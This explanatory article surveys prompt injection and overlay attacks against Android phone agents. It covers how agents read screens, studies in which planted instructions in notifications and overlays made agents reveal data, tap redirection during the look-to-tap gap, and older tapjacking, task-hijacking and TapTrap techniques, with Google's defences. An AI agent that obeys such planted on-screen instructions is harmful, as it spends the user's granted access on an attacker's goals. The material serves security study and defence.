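# Malicious Android apps and screen overlays as sources of prompt injection against phone agents

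## How a phone agent sees the screen, and how Android shows several apps on it

A phone agent is an AI model that reads a phone's screen and operates apps by tapping, swiping and typing. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as ordering groceries or sending a message, and the agent works through the same screens a person would use. Nearly everything it knows about the state of the phone therefore comes from the screen. On Android, many apps can put content on that screen, and a malicious app can use this to mislead the agent into taking actions in other apps.

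Chinese phone makers were early to build such agents. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, cite the assistants pre-installed on Honor and Vivo phones as examples. In February 2026, Google announced a framework for developers in *The Intelligent OS*. With it, Gemini, Google's AI assistant, could operate food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, at first in the United States and Korea. By November, Singh (2026) had reported in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that a larger set of automations had reached the Pixel 10 in more regions. Shaik (2026) described a similar expansion on Galaxy phones in *Gemini's AI task automation will work with dozens of apps*.

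Some assistants that people use from a phone fall outside this description. Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse run on their own virtual machines (Grush, 2026, *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*), and Duet keeps working when the phone is off. A window that a malicious app draws on the phone's display does not appear on the virtual machine's screen.

### One task, step by step

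Suppose a user asks an agent to send Alice a message. The agent's program captures the screen, which shows the home screen, and passes the picture to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input), together with the user's request and a record of any earlier steps. The model outputs one action, a tap on the messaging app's icon. The program injects the tap into Android as an input event, which Android treats much like the touch of a finger. Then the program captures the screen again. The messaging app is now open, so the model selects Alice's name from the list of chats. In later rounds it taps the text field, types the message and taps the send button. A final screenshot shows the message in the conversation, and the model reports that the task is finished.

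Wu and colleagues reconstructed this loop by reverse engineering nine agents, using a WeChat message about a meeting as their example. They found that after each action, an agent typically gives the model the new screen and the original goal, and the model judges whether the step worked. If it didn't, the agent may try a correction. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* that the loop stops when the model signals completion, the agent encounters an error it can't recover from, or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

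The model returns a description of an action, and ordinary software carries it out. *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (Schmid, 2026) shows how little software this takes. The model receives a raw screenshot and returns a position on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the phone's resolution. A script scales the position to real pixels. When a tutorial window blocked the word game that Schmid had asked the agent to play, the model returned a click at 884 across and 190 down. On a display of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the script sent a tap about 955 pixels from the left edge and 365 from the top. The tap command contained only these two coordinates, without identifying the button or the app that was supposed to receive the tap.

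In other agents, software draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields in the screenshot before passing it to the model. The model outputs a box number, which the software converts into a screen position. In either design, seconds can pass between the screenshot and the tap, and the screen may change during this look-to-tap gap.

### Screenshot and accessibility tree

Agents take in the screen in two forms, and many use both. One is the screenshot, a grid of pixels. Some agents run separate tools over it, one to recognise text and another to find icons, and then match the results by position. More advanced agents give the whole image to a single multimodal model. The main advantage of screenshots is that they work for every app. Schmid notes that web pages inside apps, and games that draw their own graphics, often provide no structured list of elements, and that automation scripts that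 rely on such lists break when a company redesigns a page.

The accessibility tree is that structured list. Android produces it for accessibility services, which were built for disabled users and let one app read and operate the screens of others. The best-known example is TalkBack, which reads the screen aloud. Google's official developer guide, *Create an accessibility service*, describes the tree as a hierarchical representation of the screen's content, with an entry for each button, list or piece of text. For Alice's chat, an entry might contain the word "Alice", the edges of the rectangle her name occupies, and a marker that the rectangle accepts clicks. An agent that has this entry does not have to work out where to tap from the pixels.

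*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents use the accessibility tree because it is cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone. The two agents in that study, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, rely on the tree first and screenshots second. Of the five agents tested by Zhang and colleagues, Open-AutoGLM uses only screenshots, while MobA combines screenshots with the tree. The choice affects which attacks can reach an agent, because an app can put text in the tree without showing it on screen, or show words in an image without including them as text in the tree.

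### Three ways to tap

Research agents most often connect to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, or ADB, a developer tool that lets a computer capture the phone's screen and send it taps. Schmid's script is a current example. The user has to switch on a debugging mode that Android keeps off by default, and the agent then usually runs on a PC beside the phone. ADB gives access to much more than the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes it as a full command line to the phone's services and data, and tests coding agents that use it to complete phone tasks without looking at the display.

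An agent can also be an ordinary app on the phone that the user has authorised as an accessibility service, which lets it read the tree in the background, click elements in other apps and perform swipes. PokeClaw, an open-source agent described by ScriptByAI, works this way and runs a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, on the phone itself. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, a policy for apps on Google Play, forbids apps from using accessibility functions to plan and carry out actions autonomously. Fixed rules such as "if X happens, do Y" are still allowed, as are autonomous tools whose core purpose is to help people with disabilities. General voice assistants do not qualify for this exception. The wording took effect on 28 January 2026. In a preview of it, Google (2025) justified the restriction by saying that an app using the API autonomously can change settings without permission,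 get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The policy does not stop people from installing such an agent from outside Google Play.

Phone makers can give their own agents system rights, so these agents need neither ADB nor the accessibility function. Wu and colleagues found that such agents often call Android's internal input functions directly, which produces touches that closely resemble a person's. Google's current example is Gemini's screen automation. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user grants Gemini permission to read and interact with other apps' screens. Gemini then works in a virtual phone environment on the device, and the user can watch its progress, stop it or take control. Android has had a basis for this since 2022, when Google added a service that can run apps on virtual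 displays separate from the visible one and inject clicks into them, according to an Android Authority article on Google's work on automated app control.

### Separate apps on a shared screen

Android keeps apps apart by default. According to *Application Sandbox*, part of the Android Open Source Project's official documentation, Android runs each app in its own process under its own user ID, much as a shared computer gives each person a separate account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. If app A tries to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission, the kernel blocks it because A's user ID lacks the right. On a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to defeat the kernel's security to escape this sandbox.

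All apps share the display. Each app draws into its own image buffers, and two system components turn these into one picture. According to the Android Open Source Project's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*, WindowManager tracks the windows' positions, their order from back to front, and which one has the input focus. SurfaceFlinger collects the buffers of all visible layers and combines them for the display. A window covers whatever lies behind it, or tints it if the window is partly transparent.

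The type of window determines what an app can put on the screen. An app's own window normally fills the display. When the user opens a messaging app, for example, it becomes the foreground app, which means Android shows its screen and sends input to it. The developer can draw anything in this window, including a copy of another company's login page or a box that looks like a message from Android. The app can also hide the status bar, which shows the clock and battery level, so that its window takes up the entire display.

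An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another app's screen. According to *LayoutParams*, Google's reference page for window settings, Android places overlays above the ordinary windows of all apps but below critical system windows such as the status bar and the keyboard. To draw an overlay, an app needs the overlay permission, which Android shows to users as "display over other apps".

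An app supplies the title and text of a notification, and Android draws them in its own panel. For a system dialog, such as a low-battery alert, Android supplies both the text and the window, and ordinary apps do not normally create windows of that class. People tend to call all of these "pop-ups", and a vision-language model may have trouble telling them apart, because an app can imitate the look of each inside a window it legitimately controls.

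Just before the agent taps Alice's name, the messaging app fills the display, a music app floats a small player over one corner, and a notification about a parcel has slid down from the top. WindowManager records which app owns each window, but the screenshot doesn't include this information. According to the Android Open Source Project's account of screen recording, SurfaceFlinger composites the apps' buffers into a single buffer before passing the picture on. A screenshot is a similarly flattened image. The model can infer from shapes and styles that the music player is probably not part of the chat, but an attacker can choose shapes and styles to defeat that inference. An app can mark a window as secure to keep it out of screenshots. This hides the window's content from the agent but doesn't help it identify which apps drew the rest of the screen.

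The accessibility tree preserves more information. For example, the identifier that Wu and colleagues give for WeChat's contact-name field begins with "com.tencent.mm", the app's internal name. An agent could use such identifiers to sort what it reads by app. But Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mind the Gap* that complex apps often strip them or use them inconsistently, which is one reason agents favour coordinates and visual matching.

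### Prompt injection and the agent's borrowed reach

Prompt injection means putting text or images in what a model reads so that it follows an attacker's instruction instead of its user's. Researchers call it indirect when the instruction arrives through content the model encounters during its work, which is the usual case on a phone. Google's help page for Gemini warns users of instructions that may be "hidden from you but visible to the AI agent". Models are vulnerable because the user's request and much of what appears on the screen are both text, and the model has to work out which sentences are instructions to follow and which are only content to read. If a box over Alice's chat contains an instruction, the model can't establish from its wording or pixels that it came from a stranger's app.

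Deivasigamani and colleagues measured how often agents fail at this. They gave MobileRun and Mobile-Use harmless tasks, such as summarising a grocery list, and planted instructions in notifications, overlays, web pages, calendar entries and other places. Most of the instructions told the agent to look up the phone's build number in the settings and include it in its answer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent followed the planted instruction and revealed the result. With the model Gemma4:31B, attacks succeeded in 82 per cent of trials on MobileRun and 75 per cent on Mobile-Use. With Qwen3.6:35B, the rates fell to 54 and 15 per cent. The choice of model clearly matters, but the two agents are harder to compare because MobileRun was tested in more configurations and against one additional type of attack. Both are fairly small models that anyone can download, so the percentages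 do not carry over to Gemini or other commercial agents. The researchers' proposed remedies include "provenance awareness", which means that an agent should keep track of which app a piece of content came from before using it in its plans.

Prompt injection is a problem for any AI system that reads untrusted material, but on a phone it also undermines the app sandbox. A malicious app cannot read a banking app's files, and without special rights it cannot send taps into the banking app's window. The agent may be able to read that window and tap in it, because the user or the phone maker has given it that access. Qian and colleagues see a fundamental conflict between Android's isolation of apps and software designed to act across them. An app that can influence the agent does not need the agent's rights, since it can get the agent to use them on its behalf. Security researchers have long called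 a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that a party with less authority misleads it into misusing its own.

An attacker can also redirect an agent's tap without influencing the model's decision, by changing what lies at the tapped coordinates. Android delivers a tap to whatever is at those coordinates, and the agents that Qian and colleagues examined do not check which app receives it. In their experiments, an app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as those for sending text messages or reading contacts, caused agents to send text messages, delete files and uninstall other apps.

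How much an attacker can gain in this way depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent with ADB access can operate most of the phone. Google designed Gemini's screen automation to use only the apps and actions that a task requires, and Gemini may hand control back to the user to enter passwords or payment details or to complete a purchase. Google states that these safeguards do not protect against every risk. Its examples of what an injected instruction might cause include an order the user never confirmed, a changed delivery address and messages sent through an app's chat.

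## Tapjacking and overlay attacks on human users

Attacks that deceive people through the shared screen are much older than phone agents. A phone user sees the same flattened picture that a screenshot records. *Knock-Knock* (2018), a paper on Android notifications, repeats an earlier observation that phishing on Android is convincing because the interface does not identify the running app.

In tapjacking, an attacker hides or disguises what a person is tapping, so that the tap does something the person doesn't expect. Google distinguishes two variants in its developer documentation. In full occlusion, the attacker covers the spot the user touches. In partial occlusion, the attacker leaves the button visible but covers something else, such as the question the user is answering.

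Phishing with a false screen also relies on appearance, but the input goes to the malicious app instead of the real one. In tapjacking, a user's tap reaches the real banking app and approves something the user did not intend. In phishing, the malicious app shows a copy of the bank's login page and receives the password. Task hijacking is one way to deliver the false screen. Android groups the screens a user has opened into tasks, which appear in the list of recent apps. The malicious app places its own screen in the banking app's task, and the user sees that screen instead of the real one when they next open the banking app.

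### The first tapjacking reports

Tapjacking descends from clickjacking, an attack on web browsers. *UI Redressing Attacks on Android Devices* (Niemietz and Schwenk, 2012) traces the idea to 2002, when Jesse Ruderman observed that one web page could load another inside an invisible frame, so that visitors clicked on a page they could not see. In 2008, Grossman and Hansen used a related trick to switch on a victim's camera or microphone through Adobe's Flash Player.

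*Framing Attacks on Smart Phones and Dumb Routers* (Rydstedt, Gourdin and colleagues, 2010) adapted clickjacking to phones and named it tapjacking. Its malicious web page loaded Twitter in a transparent frame and enlarged it until the button for publishing a post spanned the width of the screen, so almost any tap would hit it. The page also scrolled the browser's real address bar out of sight and could show a picture of a fake one. In one demonstration, the page displayed what looked like an incoming text message with "Close" and "Reply" buttons, and tapping the message published a tweet.

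The attack relied on habit, because people who get a text message know they must press one of the two buttons and do so without thinking. The attack also benefited from Safari on the iPhone keeping people signed in to websites even after the browser closed. About 14 per cent of the 500 most visited websites had some defence against framing on their main site, but the researchers found only two that also had one on their mobile site. Kevin Mahaffey of the security firm Lookout told MIT Technology Review, in *Mobile Flaw Could Cloak Clicks*, that the attack was "a bunch of small hacks hung together to create a big problem".

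In the same year, David Richardson described how an installed app might do this without a browser. According to Niemietz and Schwenk, he started from a gap in Android's trust model that let an app open another app's dialog but not press its buttons. A malicious app could trick a person into pressing them by disguising the dialog. Richardson proposed disguising it with a toast, the small message that Android shows briefly over whatever app is open, for example when the volume changes. Toasts do not respond to touch, so a tap on one passes through to whatever is beneath it. The security company modzero (2015) notes, in an account of later overlay attacks, that toasts also required no special permission.

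Jack Mannino built a working tapjacking app in 2011. It stretched a toast over the entire display, kept it there longer than toasts are meant to last, and drew a dummy button over a real one in the app below. Niemietz and Schwenk then extended the attack to many more apps. In their example, a victim installs a free calculator that has no permission to make phone calls. While the victim adds up a bill, the calculator shows a message with a confirmation button. The victim's tap on it lands on the call button of Android's phone app, which already contains a premium-rate number. The only visible sign is a small green phone icon at the top of the screen.

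The two researchers could also direct taps at the home screen. Android restricts which screens of other apps an app may open directly, but a person can reach almost anything from the home screen. This route takes more taps, which the attacker can get by having the victim play a simple game. The victim focuses on the game, where each tap seems to have its expected effect.

Google was slow to treat tapjacking as a defect. *Tapjacking, Defunct?* (2012), a post on CommonsWare's blog for Android developers, recalls that the Android security team had called it a feature. CommonsWare's own demonstration of the attack stopped working in Android 4.0.3. By then, Google had also added a touch filter, which discards a tap on a button if another app's window covers it. Developers had to switch the filter on themselves, and Niemietz and Schwenk found that even Android's phone app did not use it. In *Google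 Confirms Tapjacking Attack*, Bodden (2015) reported a flaw that still allowed tapjacking and that malware was already exploiting. He and Stephan Huber believed it affected every Android version since 2.3.

The app that displays the content can also be the one that covers it. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Touchjacking Attacks on Web in Android, iOS, and Windows Phone*, studied the small browser that apps can embed in their own screens, known on Android as WebView. The surrounding app controls where this browser appears, how large it is and what lies over it. In a touchjacking attack, the app uses this control to put a decoy over a button on a genuine website. The person sees the decoy, but their tap acts on the website under their own login.

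### False screens that arrive at the right moment

The touch filter has no effect on an overlay that consumes the tap. *Scan-and-Pay on Android is Dangerous* (2019) explains that the filter protects an app from taps that have passed through another window, but when the overlay consumes the tap, the app below receives nothing to filter. An attacker who wants a password needs this kind of overlay because the person has to type into it.

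In 2011 the security firm Trustwave published an advisory, *Focus Stealing Vulnerability in Android*, on a design flaw it had tested on versions 2.1 to 2.3. An app running in the background could bring its own screen to the front while the person was using a different app. A company blog post now hosted by LevelBlue warned that apps could use this to show fake login screens and pop-up advertisements. Anything the person typed into a fake login screen would go to the malicious app. A bank's login page that appeared in the middle of a game would look suspicious, so the attacker would also need to know when the person expected to see it.

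In 2014, Chen, Qian and Mao showed how an app could detect, without permission, which screen a user had just opened in another app. An Android app shares memory with the part of the system that draws windows, and any other app could read how much shared memory it was using. Opening a new screen changed this amount in a recognisable pattern. Attackers could record a popular app's patterns in advance, and a malicious app on the victim's phone could then use them to infer which screen was open without seeing its content. According to the University of Michigan's *Sneak attack through smartphone shared memory* (2014), the method succeeded between 82 and 92 per cent of the time on six of the seven popular apps tested, with Gmail and Chase Bank among the easiest to compromise.

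A malicious app that can infer when someone opens their banking app can show a false login page at that moment. People examine a screen less closely when they are expecting it. CommonsWare's *Defending Against Activityjack Attacks* (2014) proposed the name "activityjack" for this attack, after "activity", Android's term for a single screen of an app.

An overlay can also cover just a small part of the screen. modzero describes one that covers the amount and account number in a banking app's confirmation step, so the user sees the payment they intended but approves a different one. Confirmation in a separate app is supposed to catch tampering elsewhere, but the user still has to trust what the display shows.

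Ren and colleagues described task hijacking in 2015. Each Android task is a stack of screens, and Android normally shows the top one when the person returns to the task. An app could name a preferred task for its screens, and Android did not check that the name belonged to the same developer. A malicious app could thus place a false login page on top of the bank's own screens. The attacker no longer has to guess when to show the page, because it appears when the person opens the bank's app. Having just tapped the bank's genuine icon, the person has little reason to doubt the page.

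In 2015, Bianchi and colleagues tested with 308 participants whether attentive users could tell a genuine screen from a fake one. They noted that users could identify the current app only by its appearance, because Android had no trustworthy indicator of where a screen came from. Participants detected attacks significantly better when the researchers added such an indicator to the system. The failure was therefore partly due to what Android displayed, and users could only partly compensate by being careful.

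### Cloak and Dagger

Each of these attacks leaves some trace. After phishing, the person may wonder why the login failed. After tapjacking, the phone icon lights up or an unfamiliar screen opens. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed that an app can remove most such traces if it has both the overlay permission and permission to act as an accessibility service.

An app with only the overlay permission can change what the person sees but cannot easily detect how they respond, so its fake screen soon stops matching their actions. An app with only the accessibility service can press buttons in other apps, but the person sees the screens open and close. An app with both can read and operate the real screen while covering it with a fake one that responds as the person expects. The researchers describe this as control of the whole feedback loop between display, input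 and response.

Of 4,455 top apps on Google Play, 454 asked for the overlay permission, often to draw floating players or chat bubbles. At the time, Android granted this permission automatically to apps installed from Google Play, and it did not show users a list of permissions when they installed apps written for recent versions of Android. Only 24 of the top apps used an accessibility service. To turn one on, the user had to find it in the settings, flip a switch and press OK in a warning dialog, so the attack began by using overlays to obtain those taps.

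Android had a rule to make this difficult. An overlay could either catch a tap and receive its exact position, or let the tap through without receiving its position. An attacker using a pass-through overlay therefore could not know whether the victim had hit the hidden button, or when to show the next false screen. Fratantonio and colleagues got around the rule by covering the display with overlays that caught every tap except those in one small hole. Android then withheld the position only of taps that went through the hole, so the attacker could tell from a missing position that the tap had reached its target.

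Three such taps were enough to turn on the accessibility service, and they did not have to follow one another immediately. In the demonstration, the person saw a short tutorial with the buttons "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK", but the taps selected the malicious app in Android's settings, moved the switch and confirmed the warning. The OK button was Android's own, visible through a hole in the overlay, which covered the warning text around it.

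Google had already added a check to stop overlays from interfering with this dialog. Android marked a tap if it had passed through another window, and the OK button could then reject it. The check covered only the spot the finger touched. Fratantonio and colleagues argue that covering the button's edges matters much less than covering its context, because a person who can see the whole OK button but none of the text cannot know what they are approving. Google had reportedly judged the underlying issue to pose no practical risk and had no plans to fix it.

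The mark Android puts on obscured touches also leaked information. With only the overlay permission, the researchers laid invisible pass-through windows over the keys of the on-screen keyboard. Android reported to each window whether another one had covered the touched point, and the combined reports revealed which key the person had pressed. The app recorded everything typed, including passwords, without any mistake by the person, who saw only an ordinary keyboard.

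To steal a Facebook password, the app used both permissions. It waited until the accessibility service detected Facebook's login page, then drew a copy of the password field and login button over the real ones. After the person typed into the copy, the app entered the password in the real field, pressed the real button and removed its overlays. The person was then logged in to the correct account, without the failed login that usually follows ordinary phishing.

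Another attack played a video over the whole screen. Behind the video, the app changed the settings to allow software from outside Google Play, installed a second malicious app and gave it every permission. The switches it pressed were supposed to reject taps made while another window covered them, but Android did not mark taps from an accessibility service as covered, so the switches accepted them.

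Fratantonio and colleagues tested the tutorial, the hidden installation and the Facebook attack on 20 people recruited at a research institution. They told participants they had developed a new security mechanism and wanted to know whether it had noticeable effects. Each participant did each part twice, once with the attack and once without, in random order. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any differences, slowness or anything strange.

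None of the 20 participants noticed the hijacked taps or the hidden installation. A few reported changes in the video's sound or length, but their reports did not correlate with which run contained the attack. In the Facebook test, 18 noticed nothing. The other two saw graphical glitches caused by bugs in the prototype but did not connect them with an attack. When these two repeated the test, knowing that one of the two runs would be an attack, they could not tell which. At the end, the researchers told all participants that the app was malicious and let them explore the phone freely, but none worked out what had happened. Only two participants knew what the overlay permission allowed, and five could correctly describe an accessibility service.

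The study tested only twenty people, all from one institution. They used a borrowed phone and a test account, so they had less to lose than they would with their own. But the design also made the attacks easier to detect, because participants were looking for differences and had a clean run for comparison, which a real victim would not have. The attacks worked on a Nexus 5 with Android 6.0.1, and most were still possible when the paper appeared. Google has since tightened the rules for overlays considerably.

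### Attacks without the overlay permission

Restricting the overlay permission does not stop attacks that work without it. In September 2017, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that, on versions before Android 8, toasts could do much of what *Cloak and Dagger* had done with ordinary overlays. Android did not require the overlay permission for a toast, and an app could make one large enough to cover the display. A victim might see an installation message with a button to continue, but tapping it would approve a request underneath. As with other overlays, the victim could not tell the window's type from its appearance. Google fixed the flaw that month, though its developer documentation still lists customised toasts as a tapjacking risk.

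StrandHogg, which the Norwegian security company Promon named and published in December 2019, brought task hijacking into criminal use. When a person taps a genuine app's icon, the malicious app's screen opens inside that app's task and asks for a password, or for a permission such as access to photos or messages. The request seems to come from the genuine app, but tapping "Allow" gives the permission to the malware. A second version in 2020 achieved a similar result without the declaration in the app's configuration that scanners could look for, and it could target many apps at once. Google issued a fix for Android 8 and 9 in May 2020, and Android 10 was not vulnerable.

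PHYjacking, described by Wang and colleagues in 2022, applies the same deception to sensors other than the touchscreen. Many apps accept a fingerprint or a face as approval for a login or a payment. A malicious app with no permissions opens such an app, hides its request, and shows a screen that gives the person a different reason to touch the sensor, such as unlocking the phone. The sensor does not show what a touch will authorise, so the hidden app receives a genuine fingerprint from the right person, who thinks it was for something else.

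In *TapTrap*, Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) found a way to tapjack people without an overlay. An Android app can open another app's screen and choose the animation with which it appears, such as a slow fade. The new screen moves to the front and starts receiving taps as soon as the animation begins. If the animation keeps it almost fully transparent, the person still sees the old screen while touching the new one.

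TU Wien illustrates this with a game in which the player earns points by tapping small bugs. At some point the game opens an invisible browser on top of itself, so the player believes the game is still in front. The game then places bugs where it wants the player to touch the browser, for example behind a button that grants camera access. Earlier defences miss this attack because they look for a window covering the target, and here the target is on top.

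Beer and colleagues analysed 99,705 apps from Google Play and found that 76.3 per cent were vulnerable to TapTrap. They found none that used the technique. An app without permissions could use the attack to access sensitive data or even wipe the phone, and it worked on Android 15. All 20 participants in a user study failed to notice at least one variant. This is a weaker result than that of *Cloak and Dagger*, because some participants may have noticed other variants.

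Browser makers and Google fixed different parts of the problem. According to the researchers' published material, Firefox was vulnerable before version 136 because an app could open a web page with the same kind of animation. Google's December 2025 security bulletin included two fixes for Android versions 13 to 16. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a tapjacking attack that could lead a person to grant permissions unknowingly. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48621* attributes a second tapjacking flaw to an insecure default setting. Neither entry names TapTrap, but both flaws are in the code that handles transitions between screens, and this location and the timing make it very likely that these are Google's fixes for it. Google later withdrew several other fixes from the bulletin as incomplete, but these two were still listed after its revision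 of 6 March 2026. A phone with a security patch level older than 1 December 2025 may still be vulnerable.

### Which weaknesses an agent shares

An agent that works from screenshots has no better way than Bianchi's participants did to tell a well-made copy of a login page from the real one. Task hijacking should work on agents with little change, because an agent also opens apps by their icons and proceeds as if the right app had appeared. An agent that also reads the accessibility tree may have an advantage over a person against TapTrap, since the tree may list a screen that is too transparent to see.

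Misdirected taps are a problem for both people and phone agents, but an agent may lack a protection that people have. *Cloak and Dagger* used an accessibility service to press switches hidden behind a video. The switches were meant to reject taps while covered, but they accepted these because they came from an accessibility service. Many agents tap this way. This finding is from Android 6.0.1 and may not hold for current versions, but a defence designed for fingers cannot be assumed to work for taps that software generates.

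The largest difference is that people watch the screen continuously, while an agent looks at it and then taps without checking again. To hide a change from people, attackers needed transparent frames, full-screen videos and slow animations. In the six agents that Qian and colleagues tested, the gap between looking and tapping lasted between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds, during which an attacker can replace the entire screen without disguising the change.

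Some human weaknesses matter less for agents. An agent has no fingerprint to scan, so PHYjacking works only if the agent hands that step back to its user. An agent also does not get absorbed in a game, and it may report a small phone icon that a person would overlook. But a fake text message, which could only make Rydstedt's human victims tap in a particular place, can also serve as a prompt injection against an agent.

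## Google's restrictions on drawing over other apps

Google has responded to these attacks with a series of restrictions, most introduced with a particular Android version. Some limit which apps may draw over others or when an app may open a screen. Others control whether a tap can reach a window that another app has covered. Google designed these restrictions to protect people from tapping the wrong button or typing into the wrong window, but a prompt injection only requires an agent to read it.

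### Permission to draw

According to Google, users have had to grant the overlay permission explicitly since Android 6. They do so by turning on a switch for the app on the "Display over other apps" settings page, rather than through the usual pop-up dialog. The permission lasts until the user withdraws it and covers every overlay the app draws, regardless of content.

Some apps have received the permission without this step, as those from Google Play did at the time of *Cloak and Dagger*. Android 11 began granting it automatically, on request, to apps the user has chosen to screen calls and to apps that are recording the screen. A recording app loses the permission when it stops recording. Google intended the exception for recording apps mainly for people who broadcast their games.

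Android 11 also changed how other apps can ask for permission to draw over the screen. Previously, an app could send the user straight to its own entry in the settings, which had a single switch to turn on. Android now opens the full list of apps, and the user has to find the right one. The extra taps are a nuisance for honest developers, but an attacker also has to guide an unsuspecting user through them.

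Android 8 had already reduced what the permission allows. Before then, apps could choose among several window types, some of which appeared above parts of the system's interface. Apps built for Android 8 or later must use a dedicated overlay type that stays below critical system windows, though it can still cover the app an agent is operating.

In Android 13, Google added "restricted settings" for apps installed from outside an app store. These apps could not become accessibility services or read notifications until the user gave an extra approval on the app's information page. Android 15 extended the restriction to the overlay permission. A user who trusts the app can still give the approval, and an app from a store does not need it.

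### Screens and toasts from the background

Since Android 10, an app in the background normally cannot open a screen. This rule would have stopped the fake login pages that Trustwave warned about in 2011. But Google made several exceptions, including one for apps to which the user had granted the overlay permission. These apps could therefore draw over other apps and bring their own screens to the front.

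Before Android 12, a tap on a notification could start a background component of an app, which then opened a screen. The mobile security company NowSecure explains that developers can no longer open screens from such components. Google treats failures of its limits on opening screens from the background as security flaws. Android's security bulletin for December 2025 lists "background activity launch" among the possible consequences of the most severe flaw in the System component.

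Google restricted toasts separately. On Android 10 and earlier, an app in the background could show a toast with a customised appearance. Android 11 blocks this for apps built for that version or later. Google notes that an app could partly evade the block by queuing many toasts while it was open, because Android kept showing them after the user left the app. Android 12 stopped this.

An app that the user has just opened can still open screens. A malicious app can open another app's screen and then put its own on top, leaving part of the other app's screen visible. Google calls this an activity sandwich, and advises developers not to let other apps open their own apps' screens without a reason.

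### Touches that pass through another window

The oldest protection is the optional touch filter, which rejects taps that have passed through another app's window. It does not prevent partial occlusion, where another window covers only part of the screen. Android marks taps made under these conditions, but the developer has to write code that checks for the mark and ignores the tap. Google states that Android has no default protection against partial occlusion.

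Rufino, in *Exempt (0-opacity & NOT_TOUCHABLE) windows from occlusion detection*, describes a change that makes Android's occlusion detection ignore a pass-through window if its opacity is exactly zero. Without the exemption, a window that the user could not see might stop a button from responding. Windows with any opacity above zero still count, so that an attacker cannot build a visible cover from many nearly transparent layers.

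In Android 12, Google began blocking touches that pass through another app's window, unless the window meets one of several conditions. According to Android's *Behavior changes*, the rule applies to every app on the phone, including apps built for older versions, and developers do not have to switch it on. Touches may pass through windows that are invisible or completely transparent, and through "trusted" windows, which include the keyboard, the assistant's windows and those drawn by accessibility services. Ordinary overlays are not trusted, even though the user has granted permission for them, so touches may pass through them only if they are transparent enough.

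Android's reference page for window settings gives the calculation. Every window has an opacity between 0 and 1, which the app sets for the window as a whole. At 0.5, half of what lies underneath shows through. If an app has two overlays above the tapped point, with opacities *a* and *b*, their combined opacity is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The share of the underlying screen that remains visible through overlapping windows is the product of their transparencies, where each window's transparency is one minus its opacity. Android lets a touch through if the windows' combined opacity is no higher than 0.8, so at least a fifth of the underlying screen has to show through.

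| Overlays above the tapped point | Calculation | Combined opacity | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.03, such as very faint text | 1 − 0.97 | 0.03 | passes |
| Two at 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 | passes |
| One at 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 | passes |
| Three at 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.875 | blocked |

Android 12's default rule lets a tap pass through the faint text in the first row, but a button with the older filter switched on would reject the same tap because the text's opacity, 0.03, is above zero.

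Android calculates the combined opacity of overlays separately for each app. It then compares the highest total for any single app with the limit, according to OmniROM's *Block untrusted touches in InputDispatcher*, a copy of Google's original description of the change kept by an independent Android project. Two apps with one overlay each at 0.8 opacity would therefore both be within the limit, although together they would leave only 4 per cent of the underlying screen visible.

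The rule broke some legitimate overlay apps, and at least one phone maker complained. Google responded by automatically making pass-through overlays 20 per cent transparent, as described in Android's *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE*. An app that requests a solid pass-through window now gets one at 0.8 opacity, and touches still work. Text in such a window is slightly washed out but easy to read.

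### Later repairs

Windows that are fading in or out follow the same opacity rule. In *Use opacity rule for animating windows*, Rufino explains that people would otherwise have to wait for a closing window to disappear before they could tap what was behind it. He considered this safe because the system either controls the animation or limits it to three seconds. His reasoning concerned touches that pass through a fading window, whereas TapTrap relied on a nearly transparent window receiving the touch.

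Nan Wu's change *When an opaque window has alpha < 0.5* (2025) stops Android from delivering touches to an overlay or animating window whose opacity is below 0.5. In the accompanying tests, a tap on a window at 0.4 reaches neither that window nor the one below, while windows at 0.5 and 0.6 receive their taps normally. *ASB-A-266433089* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, links this code to CVE-2025-48621, one of the two flaws in the December 2025 bulletin that probably correspond to TapTrap. The new check makes the connection to TapTrap even more likely, since it withholds taps from a screen that the user can barely see.

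These rules depend on Android having an accurate record of what covers what on the screen, and that record has had gaps. Yang (2024), in *Include color layers in input list to fix tapjacking vulnerability*, added plain blocks of colour to the layers Android considers when deciding whether something covers a touch. Flaws that exposed Android's own dialogs to overlay attacks were still being reported in 2026, more than a decade after the first touch filter. OSV's *ASB-A-433251166* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in March, in code that passes window information between processes. An overlay attack could use it to trick a user into accepting a permission. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0048* (2026) records a similar flaw, published in June, in the code that hides windows. OSV's *ASB-A-484844380* (2026), from September, lists a fix in the Android 17 branch for a misleading screen in the app installer.

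### Whether an agent's taps obey these rules

Android's descriptions of the touch rules do not specify whether taps injected by software count as touches. No source settles the question for ADB or accessibility services, though the code offers some evidence.

The check that Wu added compares only the type and opacity of the window. It makes no exception for injected taps, and the next check in the same function deals with injected input, so both finger taps and software taps seem to go through this code. Google built the Android 12 rule into the same component, so the rule probably also applies to taps that an agent sends to a screen position. This is an inference from a few lines of code, and an experiment that sent ADB taps through overlays of different opacities would be more convincing.

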